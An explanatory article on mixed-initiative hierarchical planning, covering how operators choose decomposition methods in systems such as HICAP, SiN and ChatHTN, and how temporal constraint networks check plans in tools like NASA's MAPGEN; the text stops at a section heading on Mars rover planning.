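# Mixed-initiative hierarchical planning: people choosing how a planner pursues a goal

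## How hierarchical planning works and where a person can choose

In mixed-initiative hierarchical planning, a person and a computer program share the work of choosing how to reach a goal. The program, called the planner, stores procedures for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The person, called the operator, can choose, restrict or reject these procedures. The planner checks that the plan stays consistent as it grows and fills in any details the operator leaves open. Researchers have built such systems for military evacuation and logistics, crisis response and Mars rover operations.

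Hierarchical planning grew out of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions. A classical planner receives a starting state, a set of available actions and a goal, and it looks for any sequence of actions that makes the goal true. A hierarchical planner starts from a task instead. *Domain-Configurable Planning* (Kvarnström, 2018), a set of university lecture slides, illustrates the difference with a trip to Times Square. The classical planner searches for any actions that end with the traveller in Times Square. The hierarchical planner applies a template to the task "travel to Times Square" (taxi to the airport, fly to JFK, and so on), then refines each piece until it reaches steps that someone can carry out directly.

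### Tasks, methods and decomposition

A primitive task is an action that the plan's users can carry out directly, while an abstract task must first be broken down. Which tasks count as primitive depends on who will execute the plan. Kvarnström points out that a flight is one step for the passenger but many for the pilot.

A method is a stored way to break down one abstract task. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (1999), in *HICAP*, a paper on a planner for evacuating civilians from danger abroad, write it as a tuple with four parts:

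M = ⟨l, T, N, P⟩

Here l is a label, T is the task that the method breaks down, N is a network of subtasks, and P = ⟨p₁, …, pₖ⟩ is a list of preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone may use the method. The task network N = ⟨{T₁, …, Tₘ}, ≺⟩ is a set of tasks with an ordering, where Tᵢ ≺ Tⱼ means that Tᵢ comes before Tⱼ. When everything in P holds, the planner may replace T with N, which is called a decomposition. Both k and m may be zero. A method with no preconditions applies in any situation, and a method with no subtasks completes its task by doing nothing. For example, Kvarnström's method for moving a stack of containers moves the top one and then calls the same task again on the rest, so the library needs an empty method to end the recursion when no containers are left.

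Definitions differ on whether methods can have preconditions, which matters to a person choosing between them. Lin and Bercher's *Change the World* defines a method as only an abstract task and the sequence of tasks that replaces it, with all conditions placed on the actions. Under that definition, an operator can choose a road convoy even when the road is closed, and the problem appears only when the plan reaches the drive. If methods have their own preconditions, the planner can remove unworkable options before it shows the operator a list.

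### An evacuation in miniature

In an invented example, ninety foreign civilians are waiting in a hotel across the river from their embassy, and the abstract task is "gather evacuees at the embassy". The planner's method library, which contains all its methods for the domain, has three for this task.

| Method | Preconditions | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Escorted road convoy | A road links the evacuees to the embassy and is open; the buses have enough seats; an escort unit is free | Secure the route; send buses and escort to the evacuees; board the evacuees; drive the convoy to the embassy |
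| Helicopter lift | A landing zone near the evacuees is clear; the weather allows flying | Secure the landing zone; board the evacuees in groups; fly each group to the embassy |
| Several pickup sites | The evacuees can reach at least two sites on foot; each site has a guard team | Open the sites; direct each evacuee to the nearest; collect people from each site |

The convoy and the scattered sites both resemble real operations. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, standard US procedure is to gather evacuees in the embassy before troops deploy. But in Operation Eastern Exit, in Mogadishu, escorted transports had to collect them after the force arrived, and Operation Sharp Edge required several separate evacuations.

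### The planning loop

A hierarchical planner works through a short cycle.

1. Pick an open task, meaning an abstract task that still awaits decomposition.
2. Find the applicable methods: those for this task whose preconditions hold.
3. Choose one, and choose values for anything it leaves unspecified, such as which road or which buses.
4. Replace the task with the method's subtasks, and add their ordering and any other constraints to the plan.
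5. Repeat until only actions remain. If an open task has no applicable method, or the constraints clash, return to an earlier choice with an untried alternative and take that alternative instead. This return is backtracking.

Suppose that the road over the bridge is open, that two fifty-seat buses and an escort unit stand ready, that the hotel car park is clear for landing and that the weather is calm. No guard teams are free, so the pickup sites drop out at step 2. Two methods remain, and someone picks the convoy. Its four subtasks enter the plan, two of them abstract. "Secure the route" has two methods of its own: a drone survey, which needs a working drone, and a foot patrol, which needs three hours. With the drone survey, the full decomposition looks like this:

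- Gather evacuees at the embassy (escorted road convoy)
  - Secure the route (drone survey)
    - Fly a drone along the road
    - Post guards at the bridge
  - Send buses and escort to the hotel
  - Board the evacuees (standard boarding)
    - Inspect each evacuee for weapons
    - Seat the evacuees on the buses
  - Drive the convoy to the embassy

The innermost entries, read from top to bottom, are the plan's six actions. "Board the evacuees" has a single method with no preconditions, so it offers no choice. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues represent the parts of an evacuation that military doctrine prescribes this way, and the inspection shows why one might do so. Doctrine requires it before military transport, but according to an account they cite, no ground team was assigned the inspection during Eastern Exit, and one evacuee produced a weapon on a helicopter flight.

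If the drone breaks down with only two hours of daylight left, neither method for securing the route applies. The planner then drops the convoy and everything planned beneath it, and returns to the top task, where it can still try the helicopter lift. The convoy failed even though all three of its own preconditions held, because its subtask of securing the route had no applicable method. An operator who picks a method from a list of applicable ones therefore has no guarantee that it will lead to a complete plan.

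The order in which the planner takes up open tasks is a design decision that affects the operator. The basic algorithm in Kvarnström's slides, total-order forward decomposition, always works on the earliest task in the plan. It generates actions in the order they will be executed, so the exact state of the world is available whenever it tests a precondition. However, it cannot interleave the subtasks of different tasks. If the task is to fetch two objects from the same place, it plans two round trips unless somebody writes a separate method for fetching both. Methods that leave some of their subtasks unordered remove this limitation but need a more complicated algorithm. A fixed order also prevents the operator from choosing what to work on next. Allen and Ferguson (2002) hold that a planner for joint work must not use a fixed search strategy, because people follow no simple top-down or bottom-up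 order when they decide which subproblem to take up.

### Where a person can step in

Each pass through the loop contains several choice points, moments at which more than one continuation is open. The fullest early inventory comes from Tate (1994), in *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2*, a description of a planner from the University of Edinburgh. O-Plan2 keeps an agenda of everything the plan still lacks, and an operator may influence:

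- which agenda item to process next;
- which method to apply (O-Plan2 calls methods schemas);
- which values to give to open variables, such as the choice of bus;
- how to order steps that the method leaves unordered;
- which alternative to turn to, whether after a failure or because the operator dislikes the current line.

Tate presented much of this as a design still to be completed. For the operator's own requests, the immediate target was little more than views of the plan and a facility for setting variables. The operator may restrict a variable to some of its possible values, and the planner stores the excluded values as a separate alternative so that it can return to them if the restricted version fails. The software can also prompt the operator to set a variable. If the operator declines, the planner sets it automatically.

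Some of these choices affect the plan more than others. Picking a different bus doesn't change the overall structure of the evacuation, but choosing the convoy rules out every plan that involves a helicopter and determines which choices come up later. So for a person with limited time, the method is usually the choice worth making.

### The origin of mixed-initiative planning

Much of the early work on sharing these choices took place in the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency and an Air Force laboratory. The programme spent its first three or four years on military transport, according to *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), BBN's final report on the programme's shared software. The programme's first product, DART, let transport staff generate, evaluate and modify plans rapidly, and the military used an early version during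 Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm.

The programme had a working group on mixed-initiative planning. A problem from its December meeting at Yale, which Drew McDermott wrote up and Tate reproduces, still illustrates the difficulty well. An operator likes a finished transport plan, except that C-5A aircraft, the largest in the fleet, carry field rations in the early stages, when they ought to be free for tanks and other outsized loads. The operator crosses out those assignments, and the software has to interpret the edit. If it merely raises the penalty for using C-5As on rations, the next run may bring the assignments back, because other penalties that the operator cannot see outweigh the new one. If it treats the edit as a hard rule, the schedule may get worse without anyone noticing. Tate's answer was to let the operator open a new option within the plan, bar C-5As from carrying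 rations in that option, and look at the consequences.

By 1996 the term "mixed-initiative" was in use among planning researchers, and it appears in five titles on the contents list that AAAI (1996) published for the programme's collected papers. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, described their aim as having a person and a computer work closely together on problems that neither could manage alone. Mixed initiative is usually defined, as in the magazine feature *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, as each party contributing what it does best at the time when it is most useful. In planning this means that both the person and the software make decisions and either may act first. Tate went further and put neither of them in charge. Tate's architecture allows an operator to expand the whole plan while the software fills in details, a fully automatic planner to ask an occasional question,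 and anything between. Lin and Bercher use the term more narrowly, for the handling of a person's requests to change a plan or a planning model.

### Three kinds of human control

People can control a hierarchical planner before, during and after planning, and the three differ in what they allow.

Before planning, people write the methods, which takes a good deal of specialist labour and fixes the range of possible plans. For example, whoever writes the convoy method decides that a convoy needs an escort, long before anyone knows the hotel or the road. After planning, a person approves or rejects the finished plan. They can see the whole plan, but a bare yes or no gives the planner almost no information, and even a specific objection runs into McDermott's problem. During planning, the operator chooses among the methods when the software needs one, with the facts of the case at hand. Mixed-initiative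 hierarchical planning is concerned with this last kind of control, which Grover (2020) describes as people entering "the land of automated planners" and manipulating their internal search.

The three kinds often belong to different people. In Tate's scheme, a domain expert sets the bounds of the application and specialists add detail within them, while a "planner user" selects alternatives, restricts options and checks that the result meets the requirements. Another person, the task assigner, decides which task the software should take on.

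That last role marks the limit of the operator's choice, which covers the means but not the goal. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues state explicitly that in an evacuation every task listed in doctrine needs attention, so the operator chooses how to perform a task but never whether to. What counts as a goal depends on the level of the hierarchy. "Gather evacuees at the embassy" is a goal for the officer choosing between buses and helicopters, but it was a means for the commander one level up, who could have had the evacuees leave from several places without going through the embassy. Each choice of method sets fixed goals for whoever plans the level below.

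### The edge of the library

The method library also limits the operator's choices. According to Kvarnström, a hierarchical planner uses only the methods that exist for a given task and never tries arbitrary actions, so it needs a useful method for everything it has to do. In the example, a river runs between the hotel and the embassy. If the embassy has a boat at its dock, anyone looking at a map will think of using it, but the planner will never propose it because no method includes boats. The operator can therefore choose among only three options, or fewer if preconditions rule some out.

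One solution is to write very permissive methods. Kvarnström shows that a task called "do something", with one method for every available action, lets the hierarchical planner combine actions freely, but also turns it back into an unguided search and so loses the guidance that methods are meant to provide. Allen and Ferguson instead ask for a planner that can build, under human direction, plans it could not otherwise produce, and can then check and reason about them. HICAP lets the operator delete or replace any part of the task tree by hand. The operator can therefore add the launch to the plan, but the software has no stored preconditions for testing whether the launch is a good idea.

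A planner could in principle go further and repair its own library. If the operator insists that a plan is valid, the planner would look for changes to its methods that make the plan derivable. Lin and Bercher studied this problem for methods whose subtasks form a fixed sequence, allowing changes that insert actions into existing methods or remove actions from them. Deciding whether such changes exist is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The problem stays that hard even when the operator also names the methods that should have produced the plan. It becomes tractable if each of the named methods also breaks down a different task.

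## Picking a method for each task

In HICAP (Hierarchical Interactive Case-based Architecture for Planning), built by the Naval Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland, the operator chooses which task to work on and which method to use to break it down. The software finds candidate methods, prompts for missing facts and records who is responsible for what.

The technique comes from customer support. Help-desk software stored past problems with their solutions, and staff narrowed the list by answering questions until one stored problem looked close enough to the new one. *Advances in conversational case-based reasoning* (Aha, McSherry and Yang, 2006) credits Inference Corporation with pioneering this. HICAP applies it to planning, with tasks in place of problems and methods in place of solutions.

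### From doctrine to a single task

HICAP shows the operator a tree of more than 200 tasks. The developers encoded the tasks and their order from US evacuation doctrine. The top level includes sending in a forward command element, sending in the main force, processing the evacuees and preparing a safe haven. Next to the tree is a chart of the joint task force, the multi-service force that carries out the operation, with links from tasks to the units responsible. The operator can edit all of this. The links make it easier to spot a task that no unit owns, like the weapons inspection in Eastern Exit.

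Muñoz-Avila and colleagues argued that commanders would reject any planning tool that didn't start from doctrine, leave them in control and give them access to past operations. They based this on doctrine, case studies and consultations with planning experts, not on trials with commanders.

Tasks that doctrine breaks down in only one way appear already expanded, so the operator makes decisions only about tasks that have several methods. Selecting one of these tasks opens a dialogue.

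### The dialogue

The dialogue window shows one list of methods that could break down the selected task and another of unanswered questions about the situation. The questions come from the methods, because HICAP stores each precondition as a question with the answer that the method requires. The operator can answer any of the displayed questions, in any order, and each answer re-ranks both lists. The dialogue ends when the operator picks a method.

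Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues (1999), in *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning*, walk through an example in which the task is to select assembly areas for the evacuees. The steps, completed from the companion paper on HICAP, are as follows:

1. The software lists the methods for this task. Standard procedure is to use the embassy, but the list also has alternatives.
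2. One question is whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees. The operator answers "uncertain".
3. A method for exactly this situation rises to the top, and the operator picks it.
4. The task gains two subtasks. Sending a drone to look is an action, but determining whether hostile forces are present needs a method of its own.
5. The operator selects that subtask, which opens a new dialogue, and picks the alternative in which the drone detects hostile forces.
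6. This adds a subtask for dealing with them. After one more answer, the closest match is the record of Eastern Exit, which contributes two actions: assign an escort strong enough to deter an attack, and escort the evacuees to the embassy.

In step 5 the operator picks "the drone detects hostile forces" before any drone has flown, so this "method" is an assumption about what will happen. This is useful because military planners prepare alternatives to their main plan in case key events go differently, and in HICAP they can build an alternative by choosing a different branch. The software does not help when something unforeseen happens during the operation.

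An operator can also change an earlier answer. HICAP then re-ranks the methods but does not change the plan, so the operator has to notice when a previously chosen method no longer looks good and replace it.

HICAP ranks questions by how often they occur among the highest-ranked methods. This is simple and works even when methods have quite different preconditions, but it ignores how useful an answer would be and how hard it would be to get. Aha, McSherry and Yang describe other systems that favour the question expected to narrow the options most, and one system, CaseAdvisor, that weighs the quality of the information against the effort of obtaining it. That effort matters in an evacuation, where finding out whether a road is safe may take a drone flight. HICAP partly addresses this by accepting "uncertain" as an answer and storing methods for that case.

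Choosing each method in a separate dialogue requires many decisions when a plan has hundreds of tasks. Later planners such as PASSAT let operators give advice that covers many choices at once.

### Strict and partial matching

The planning loop described earlier discards a method as soon as one of its preconditions fails. HICAP applies this rule to only some of its methods. It has two kinds of method, both stored in the same format and loosely called cases.

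Standard operating procedures come from manuals and describe how to do a task in a typical situation. The operator can pick one only if every one of its questions has a matching answer. Recorded episodes come from reports on past operations and describe what people did when the standard procedure did not fit. The operator can pick an episode even if some of its questions are unanswered or have answers that don't match. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues recommend using a standard procedure whenever all of its preconditions hold and the most similar episode otherwise.

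This difference exists because a standard procedure is supposed to work under its listed conditions, so it makes little sense to apply it when they don't hold. An episode is only a record of something that worked once. The next evacuation will never match it in every detail, so strict matching would rule out nearly all episodes, even in the unusual situations for which the library includes them.

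The drawback is that the software can no longer guarantee that the episodes it lists fit the situation. If an episode's conditions hold only in part, the operator has to judge whether the differences matter, with only HICAP's similarity score as a guide.

### The ranking formula

HICAP compares the answers so far, q, with the conditions of a case, c:

score(q, c) = (matches − mismatches) / (number of conditions in c)

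A condition with no answer counts as neither a match nor a mismatch. The score is 1 if every condition matches, −1 if every condition fails, and 0 if the operator hasn't answered anything.

Take two methods from the hotel example, the escorted road convoy with its three conditions and the helicopter lift with its two. Suppose that both are recorded episodes and that the operator's answers arrive in this order:

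| New answers | Convoy | Helicopter lift |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0/3 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Road open: yes. Landing zone clear: yes | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Enough seats: yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Escort unit free: no | (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Weather allows flying: no | (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 |

The higher-ranked method changes with every row after the first. In the last row the convoy ranks higher, though neither method fully fits. If both had been standard procedures, the operator could not have picked either.

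The formula gives every condition equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish conditions that make a method impossible from those that make it riskier. If the escort were available but the road were closed, the convoy would still score 0.33 and rank first, although it cannot drive on a closed road and might manage without an escort.

Early on, the score also favours methods with few conditions. One match raises the helicopter method's score by 0.5 but the convoy's by 0.33, so the helicopter method leads in the second row only because its author listed fewer conditions. HICAP's developers seem to have known of a similar problem, since Aha, Breslow and Muñoz-Avila cite a 1998 laboratory report titled *Correcting for length biasing in conversational case scoring*. The operator may pick any episode, but these distortions still matter because the list's order can sway the choice.

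If one case's conditions in HICAP's library are a subset of another's, the case with fewer conditions keeps the other from appearing. The software can alert the operator to such pairs so that someone can revise or delete one of them. For example, if a third method, a night-time lift, had the same two conditions as the ordinary lift plus darkness, the ordinary lift would hide it, even at night, until someone fixed the conflict.

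The operator decides when to stop answering questions. Many dialogue systems stop when a score passes a threshold, but Aha, McSherry and Yang object that a better option might still emerge if the dialogue continued. They describe a recommender called Top Case that stops only when no remaining answer could change the result. In the third row of the table it would be too early to stop, because either method could still finish ahead. But if the operator had learned at the outset that the landing zone was blocked, the remaining questions would be unnecessary for choosing between the two, because the lift could never score above 0 and the convoy, with an open road and enough seats, could never score below 0.33.

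### Eighty simulated evacuations

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested HICAP on a single decision: how to move 64 evacuees from a crossroads outside a city to the embassy. The route ran through heavy tree cover and then past a local government complex. The four options each used eight vehicles carrying eight evacuees apiece: armoured trucks, armoured trucks escorted by eight tanks, transport helicopters, and transport helicopters escorted by eight attack helicopters.

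Two researchers ran the test. One used HICAP, and the other ran a Marine Corps version of a simulator that the US Army had developed for training exercises. The hostile infantry teams carried anti-tank missiles in one scenario and anti-air missiles in the other. The researchers placed them in the same positions both times, chosen so that the two sides would meet. The researcher using HICAP did not know what weapons the enemy had and had to find out through the dialogue.

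This researcher chose escorted helicopters in the scenario with anti-tank missiles and escorted trucks in the one with anti-air missiles. The team then simulated all four options ten times in each scenario, for a total of 80 runs of about 15 minutes each. The table gives mean casualties, with standard deviations in brackets where Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report them. Evacuee casualties are individual people, while friendly and hostile losses are military teams.

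| Losses | Trucks | Trucks with escort | Helicopters | Helicopters with escort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuees, anti-tank | 6.4 (5.1) | 3.2 (10.1) | 56.0 (9.2) | 0 |
| Evacuees, anti-air | 0 | 0 | 64.0 (0.0) | 20.0 (18.6) |
| Friendly teams, anti-tank | 0.8 (0.6) | 7.4 (1.5) | 7.0 (1.2) | 0.8 (1.5) |
| Friendly teams, anti-air | 0 | 0 | 8.0 (0.0) | 6.3 (4.4) |
| Hostile teams, anti-tank | 5.5 (1.3) | 6.5 (1.8) | 0 | 8.0 (0.0) |
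| Hostile teams, anti-air | 4.2 (0.8) | 7.6 (0.6) | 0 | 5.7 (2.9) |

The researchers compared the choices made with HICAP against three simple strategies. Random choice is the average of all four options, and the heuristic of always sending an escort is the average of the two escorted ones. The last is the plan used most often in recent evacuations, which was escorted land vehicles. Averaging the columns above gives these losses:

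| Strategy | Evacuees, anti-tank | Friendly teams, anti-tank | Evacuees, anti-air | Friendly teams, anti-air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice made with HICAP | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 16.4 | 4.0 | 21.0 | 3.6 |
| Always escort | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Most frequent plan | 3.2 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that HICAP led to better plans overall because the choice could differ between scenarios. This is true of the averages, but in the anti-air scenario the plan chosen with HICAP was the same as its strongest competitor, the most frequent plan. Unescorted trucks also lost no evacuees or friendly teams in that scenario, so the escort affected only enemy losses.

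In the anti-tank scenario, the gap in evacuee casualties, 3.2 against 0, is weaker evidence than it looks because it came entirely from one run. Ten casualty counts can have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 10.1 only if one of them is 32 and the other nine are zero. Those 32 casualties are equivalent to four full trucks of evacuees. The gap in friendly losses, 7.4 teams against 0.8, is much stronger evidence.

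None of the three baseline strategies takes the enemy's weapons into account. The experiment therefore shows that a person who finds out what missiles the enemy has can beat a fixed rule, and that HICAP's questions were enough to bring out that information. An experienced officer might well have asked about missiles without any software, but the experiment did not test unaided planners. The user was a researcher, not a military planner. The test also had only one decision, so it could not show whether methods picked from a list fit together further down the tree, where the hotel convoy ran into trouble.

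### Whole plans and recorded lessons

HICAP's developers next intended to test complete plans and run controlled studies with military planners. By 2001 they had tested complete plans, using a program in place of the operator. Aha, Weber and colleagues (2001) explain in *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* that they had no access to operational planners because nobody had scheduled HICAP for a military training exercise.

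By then the operator could break down a task by hand, through the dialogue, or by passing it to an automatic planner. Aha and colleagues added a module that monitors these choices and interrupts with relevant lessons from past operations. One lesson from the Navy's files, for example, is that a force going to a tropical climate should take a third more medical supplies than usual. If the current task and conditions are similar enough to those of a lesson, the software suggests a replacement task, and the operator can accept it or carry on.

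They produced 100 plans with lessons and 100 without, each 18 steps long and from the same starting situations, and ran every plan ten times through an evaluation program. Lessons cut the mean duration of the operation from 39 hours 50 minutes to 32 hours 48 minutes, and evacuee casualties from 11.48% to 8.69%. The reported significance tests cover only two measures of duration, at the lenient 10% level.

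The result is limited evidence of how useful the lessons would be in a real operation. The researchers chose 11 lessons from a store of 5,120 and built both the evaluation program and HICAP's knowledge base around the applicable ones, so plans that followed the lessons were likely to score well. The simulated operator also couldn't show how people react when a program interrupts them with advice, because it always answered the highest-ranked question it could and stopped once a solution passed a 50% similarity threshold.

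### When the software lacks a fact

The automatic planner among the three options was SHOP, which always works on the earliest open task. Unlike HICAP's dialogue, it can do arithmetic, such as working out whether a helicopter needs to refuel in flight. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (2001), in *SiN*, describe an algorithm that joins the two and lets control pass back and forth between them:

- While SHOP has control, it breaks down every task for which it has an applicable method. If it has none but the dialogue has cases for the task, control passes to the dialogue.
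- While the dialogue has control, the operator chooses among the cases whose preconditions hold. If there are none, or the operator declines them all, control returns to SHOP, as long as SHOP can break down the task.

If neither rule applies, SiN backtracks, and if it cannot backtrack it reports failure.

Under these rules, the operator gets a say only in tasks that SHOP cannot handle with the methods in its library, however minor those tasks are. If the library held both the convoy and the helicopter lift as ordinary methods, SHOP would apply one of them without asking, even though this choice affects the evacuation most. This arrangement saves the operator's time, but it can leave the most important decisions to SHOP.

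SHOP and the dialogue share one description of the world, called the state, and each answer from the operator is added to it as a fact. If the state doesn't include whether it is raining at the evacuation site, the operator answers, and SHOP can then use that answer when it chooses methods on its own. SiN has no step for checking an answer or marking it as uncertain, so one careless reply can affect later choices that the operator never sees.

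SiN also redrew the line between strict and partial matching. In HICAP the line ran between two kinds of method, whereas in SiN it runs through the middle of each case. Every case has preconditions, which must all hold, and a separate set of preferences, which only affect its rank. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of travelling from a staging base to the evacuation site:

| | Helicopters | Ground transport |
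|---|---|---|
| Must hold | Helicopters are available at the base | Ground transport is available at the base |
| Affects rank only | Weather is fine | Weather is rainy; evacuees are not in imminent danger |

If both kinds of transport are available, an operator who reports rain and no imminent danger sees ground transport ranked first but can still choose to fly. If there are no helicopters, flying is not on the list. This addresses the main weakness of HICAP's score, which gave a closed road no more weight than a missing escort, but someone now has to decide in advance which conditions are essential. It can also exclude usable cases, because a precondition holds only if the state contains it. If nobody has recorded that helicopters are available, the helicopter case is not shown, and the dialogue may never ask about them because its questions come from the preferences of the cases on display.

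Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that SiN is correct if SHOP's incomplete library and the stored cases are all instances of methods and actions in some larger, complete library. Correct here means that if SiN returns a plan, SHOP could have produced the same plan from any such library, and if SiN finds no plan, at least one such library has no solution either. The proof assumes that tasks come in a fixed order. It also ignores the preferences and takes the state as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the operator's answers are true or that the chosen plan is good.

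The experiments measured how much the operator's answers influence the plan, again with a program in the operator's place. In one domain, the program planned trips from Washington to New York with a bias towards bus, train or plane, always picking the highest-ranked case and breaking ties at random. There were 100 plans for each bias, and each plan ran ten times in a simulator with random delays. The plans differed as the biases would suggest. Plane trips were fastest at 375 minutes, but they cost the most and succeeded only 77% of the time because of missed connections. Bus trips took 676 minutes, cost a quarter as much and succeeded 92% of the time. In an evacuation domain, a preference for helicopters led to shorter operations than a preference for ground vehicles (38.5 hours against 48.1) and fewer evacuee casualties (11% against 16%).

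So the answers do steer the plan, but the experiments don't separate facts, such as "It is raining", from preferences, such as "I would rather take the train". Operators express both by answering the same questions. An operator who wants to go by road could get that result by reporting bad weather, but SHOP would then plan the rest of the operation for rain. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that real operators could do better or worse than their program.

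*Integrating Conversational Case Retrieval with Generative Planning* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 2000), an earlier paper on the same system, reports another benefit, that SiN needed "quadratically fewer cases" in a travel domain. A likely reason is that general methods can combine any starting point with any destination, while a library of cases alone would need an entry for each pair.

### ChatGPT in the operator's place

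Two of HICAP's developers later used a language model to make up for missing methods. In *ChatHTN* (2025), by Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, the planner works much as SHOP does until it meets a task that its own methods cannot complete. It then sends ChatGPT the task, the available actions and the current state, and asks for a sequence of actions. In SiN, the operator would choose a case at this point.

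Because the suggestion may be wrong, ChatHTN checks it. Each abstract task has a list of effects that should hold once it is done, and the planner adds a step after the task's last action to verify them. For the hotel evacuation, this step would test whether all ninety civilians are at the embassy. If the test fails, the planner rejects that attempt and tries another or gives up. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo were surprised to find that handwritten methods needed these checks too, since methods that had always worked together could produce wrong plans once ChatGPT's steps came between them.

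They tested the system by hiding methods in three small domains and allowing up to five attempts per problem, because ChatGPT's answers varied. When they hid every method for the main package-delivery task, the system succeeded on the fourth attempt. When they made problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, but the checks caught the error each time. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025) then saved each verified suggestion as a general method, replacing the specific people and places with variables and working out its preconditions. The new methods enter the library without human review. Reusing them reduced calls to ChatGPT in both test domains without reducing the number of problems solved.

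ChatGPT takes over only part of what the operator did in SiN. It proposes steps when the planner lacks a method, but nobody supplies missing facts, and the verification step checks the plan against the same stored state that ChatGPT used. If that state wrongly lists a bridge as open, a plan to send a convoy across it will still pass verification.

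## Checking constraints while a person builds the plan

HICAP's dialogue compares each method with the situation, but it doesn't test whether the methods an operator has picked fit into the time available. An operator could choose sensible ways to inspect the evacuees and drive them to the embassy, then discover that the two methods together miss the deadline. Other planners recheck the plan after every change. NASA used one of them, MAPGEN, to plan the daily work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity from 2004.

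### Time limits as a network

MAPGEN's time checks rest on the simple temporal network, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, treat as the easy case of a broader theory. Its unknowns are time points, such as the moment when a drive starts. Each constraint limits the difference between two time points to a single interval:

a ≤ Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b

A clock time fits the same form, because it is a difference from a fixed starting moment.

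For the convoy from the hotel, let S be the start of the weapons inspection, D the convoy's departure and A its arrival at the embassy. The inspection, including the time it takes to seat everyone, lasts at least 20 minutes. The drive takes 60 to 90 minutes, and everything must be over within 120. Each limit becomes an upper bound on a difference:

| Limit | As an upper bound |
|---|---|
| The inspection lasts at least 20 minutes | S − D ≤ −20 |
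| The drive takes at least 60 minutes | D − A ≤ −60 |
| The drive takes at most 90 minutes | A − D ≤ 90 |
| Everything is over within 120 minutes | A − S ≤ 120 |

Adding the upper bounds A − S ≤ 120 and D − A ≤ −60 gives D − S ≤ 60, so the inspection can last at most an hour, even though nobody wrote that limit down. To find all such implied limits, a computer treats each upper bound as an arrow whose length is the bound and finds the shortest path between every two points. This is quick even for large plans.

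If the operator decides on a 50-minute inspection, the first row becomes S − D ≤ −50, and adding A − S ≤ 120 gives A − D ≤ 70. The longest possible drive drops from 90 minutes to 70.

A 70-minute inspection is impossible. Adding the three bounds that now matter gives

(S − D) + (D − A) + (A − S) ≤ −70 − 60 + 120 = −10

Each time point appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is always zero, which is not less than −10. In the graph, the three arrows form a loop with a negative total length, called a negative cycle. Dechter and colleagues prove that some schedule satisfies every constraint if and only if the graph has no negative cycle, a result they credit to earlier work.

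The sum above shows why a negative cycle rules out any schedule. To show that a schedule exists when there is no negative cycle, let d₀ⱼ be the shortest distance from the starting point to point j, and let aᵢⱼ be the length of the arrow from i to j. The shortest path to j can't be longer than the shortest path to i followed by that arrow, so d₀ⱼ − d₀ᵢ ≤ aᵢⱼ, which is the constraint itself. Setting every time point to its shortest distance from the start therefore gives a valid schedule. With the original 20-minute minimum, the convoy leaves at minute 60 and arrives at minute 120.

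The three clashing constraints (an inspection of at least 70 minutes, a drive of at least 60 and an overall limit of 120) form the nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. It is minimal because removing any one of them lets the other two hold. The nogood leaves out the 90-minute limit on the drive, which plays no part in the clash. The total of −10 means that the operator has to make up ten minutes by shortening the inspection, shortening the drive, moving the deadline later or some mixture of these.

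These networks suit a person who is building a plan step by step. The software can show a range for each event, here minutes 20 to 60 for the departure and 80 to 120 for the arrival, and each time in a range belongs to at least one complete schedule. The operator can set the event times in any order without reaching a dead end, as long as the software updates the remaining ranges after each choice. The update is necessary because a departure at minute 60 and an arrival at minute 80 are each possible, but not together.

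The network cannot express a choice between alternatives. If the only escort unit must accompany both the convoy and a supply run, one trip has to come first, and no single interval allows either order while ruling out overlap. Dechter and colleagues give the example of a man who gets to work in 30 to 40 minutes by car or in at least 60 by bus. In general, a computer has to try the combinations of alternatives, and ten two-way choices give 1,024 combinations. A planner can avoid this by picking one order and adding it to the network as an ordinary constraint. The network then works as before, but it contains a rule that no person asked for, which caused trouble for MAPGEN's operators.

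### Reporting a violation or preventing it

Software can check these constraints passively or enforce them actively. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues (2003), in *MAPGEN Planner*, give the example of a rover that must take a picture between 10:10 and 10:30. With passive checking, the operator can put the picture anywhere on the timeline, and the software reports a violation if it falls outside that window. With active enforcement, the picture stops at 10:30 if the operator tries to drag it later.

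Spacecraft teams had traditionally checked plans passively. APGEN, a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), let an operator assemble activities into a plan, then calculated the use of power and other resources and highlighted any violations of flight rules, which govern how to operate a spacecraft safely. The operator then changed the plan by hand and checked it again. Fixing one violation could cause another, and the software did not help find a repair.

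Active enforcement removes this cycle for any rule the network can represent, but it also prevents the operator from passing through an invalid plan on the way to a valid one. For example, if two activities must not overlap, an operator who wants to swap them one at a time would have to move the first through a position where they overlap, which enforcement doesn't allow.

### Planning a day on Mars

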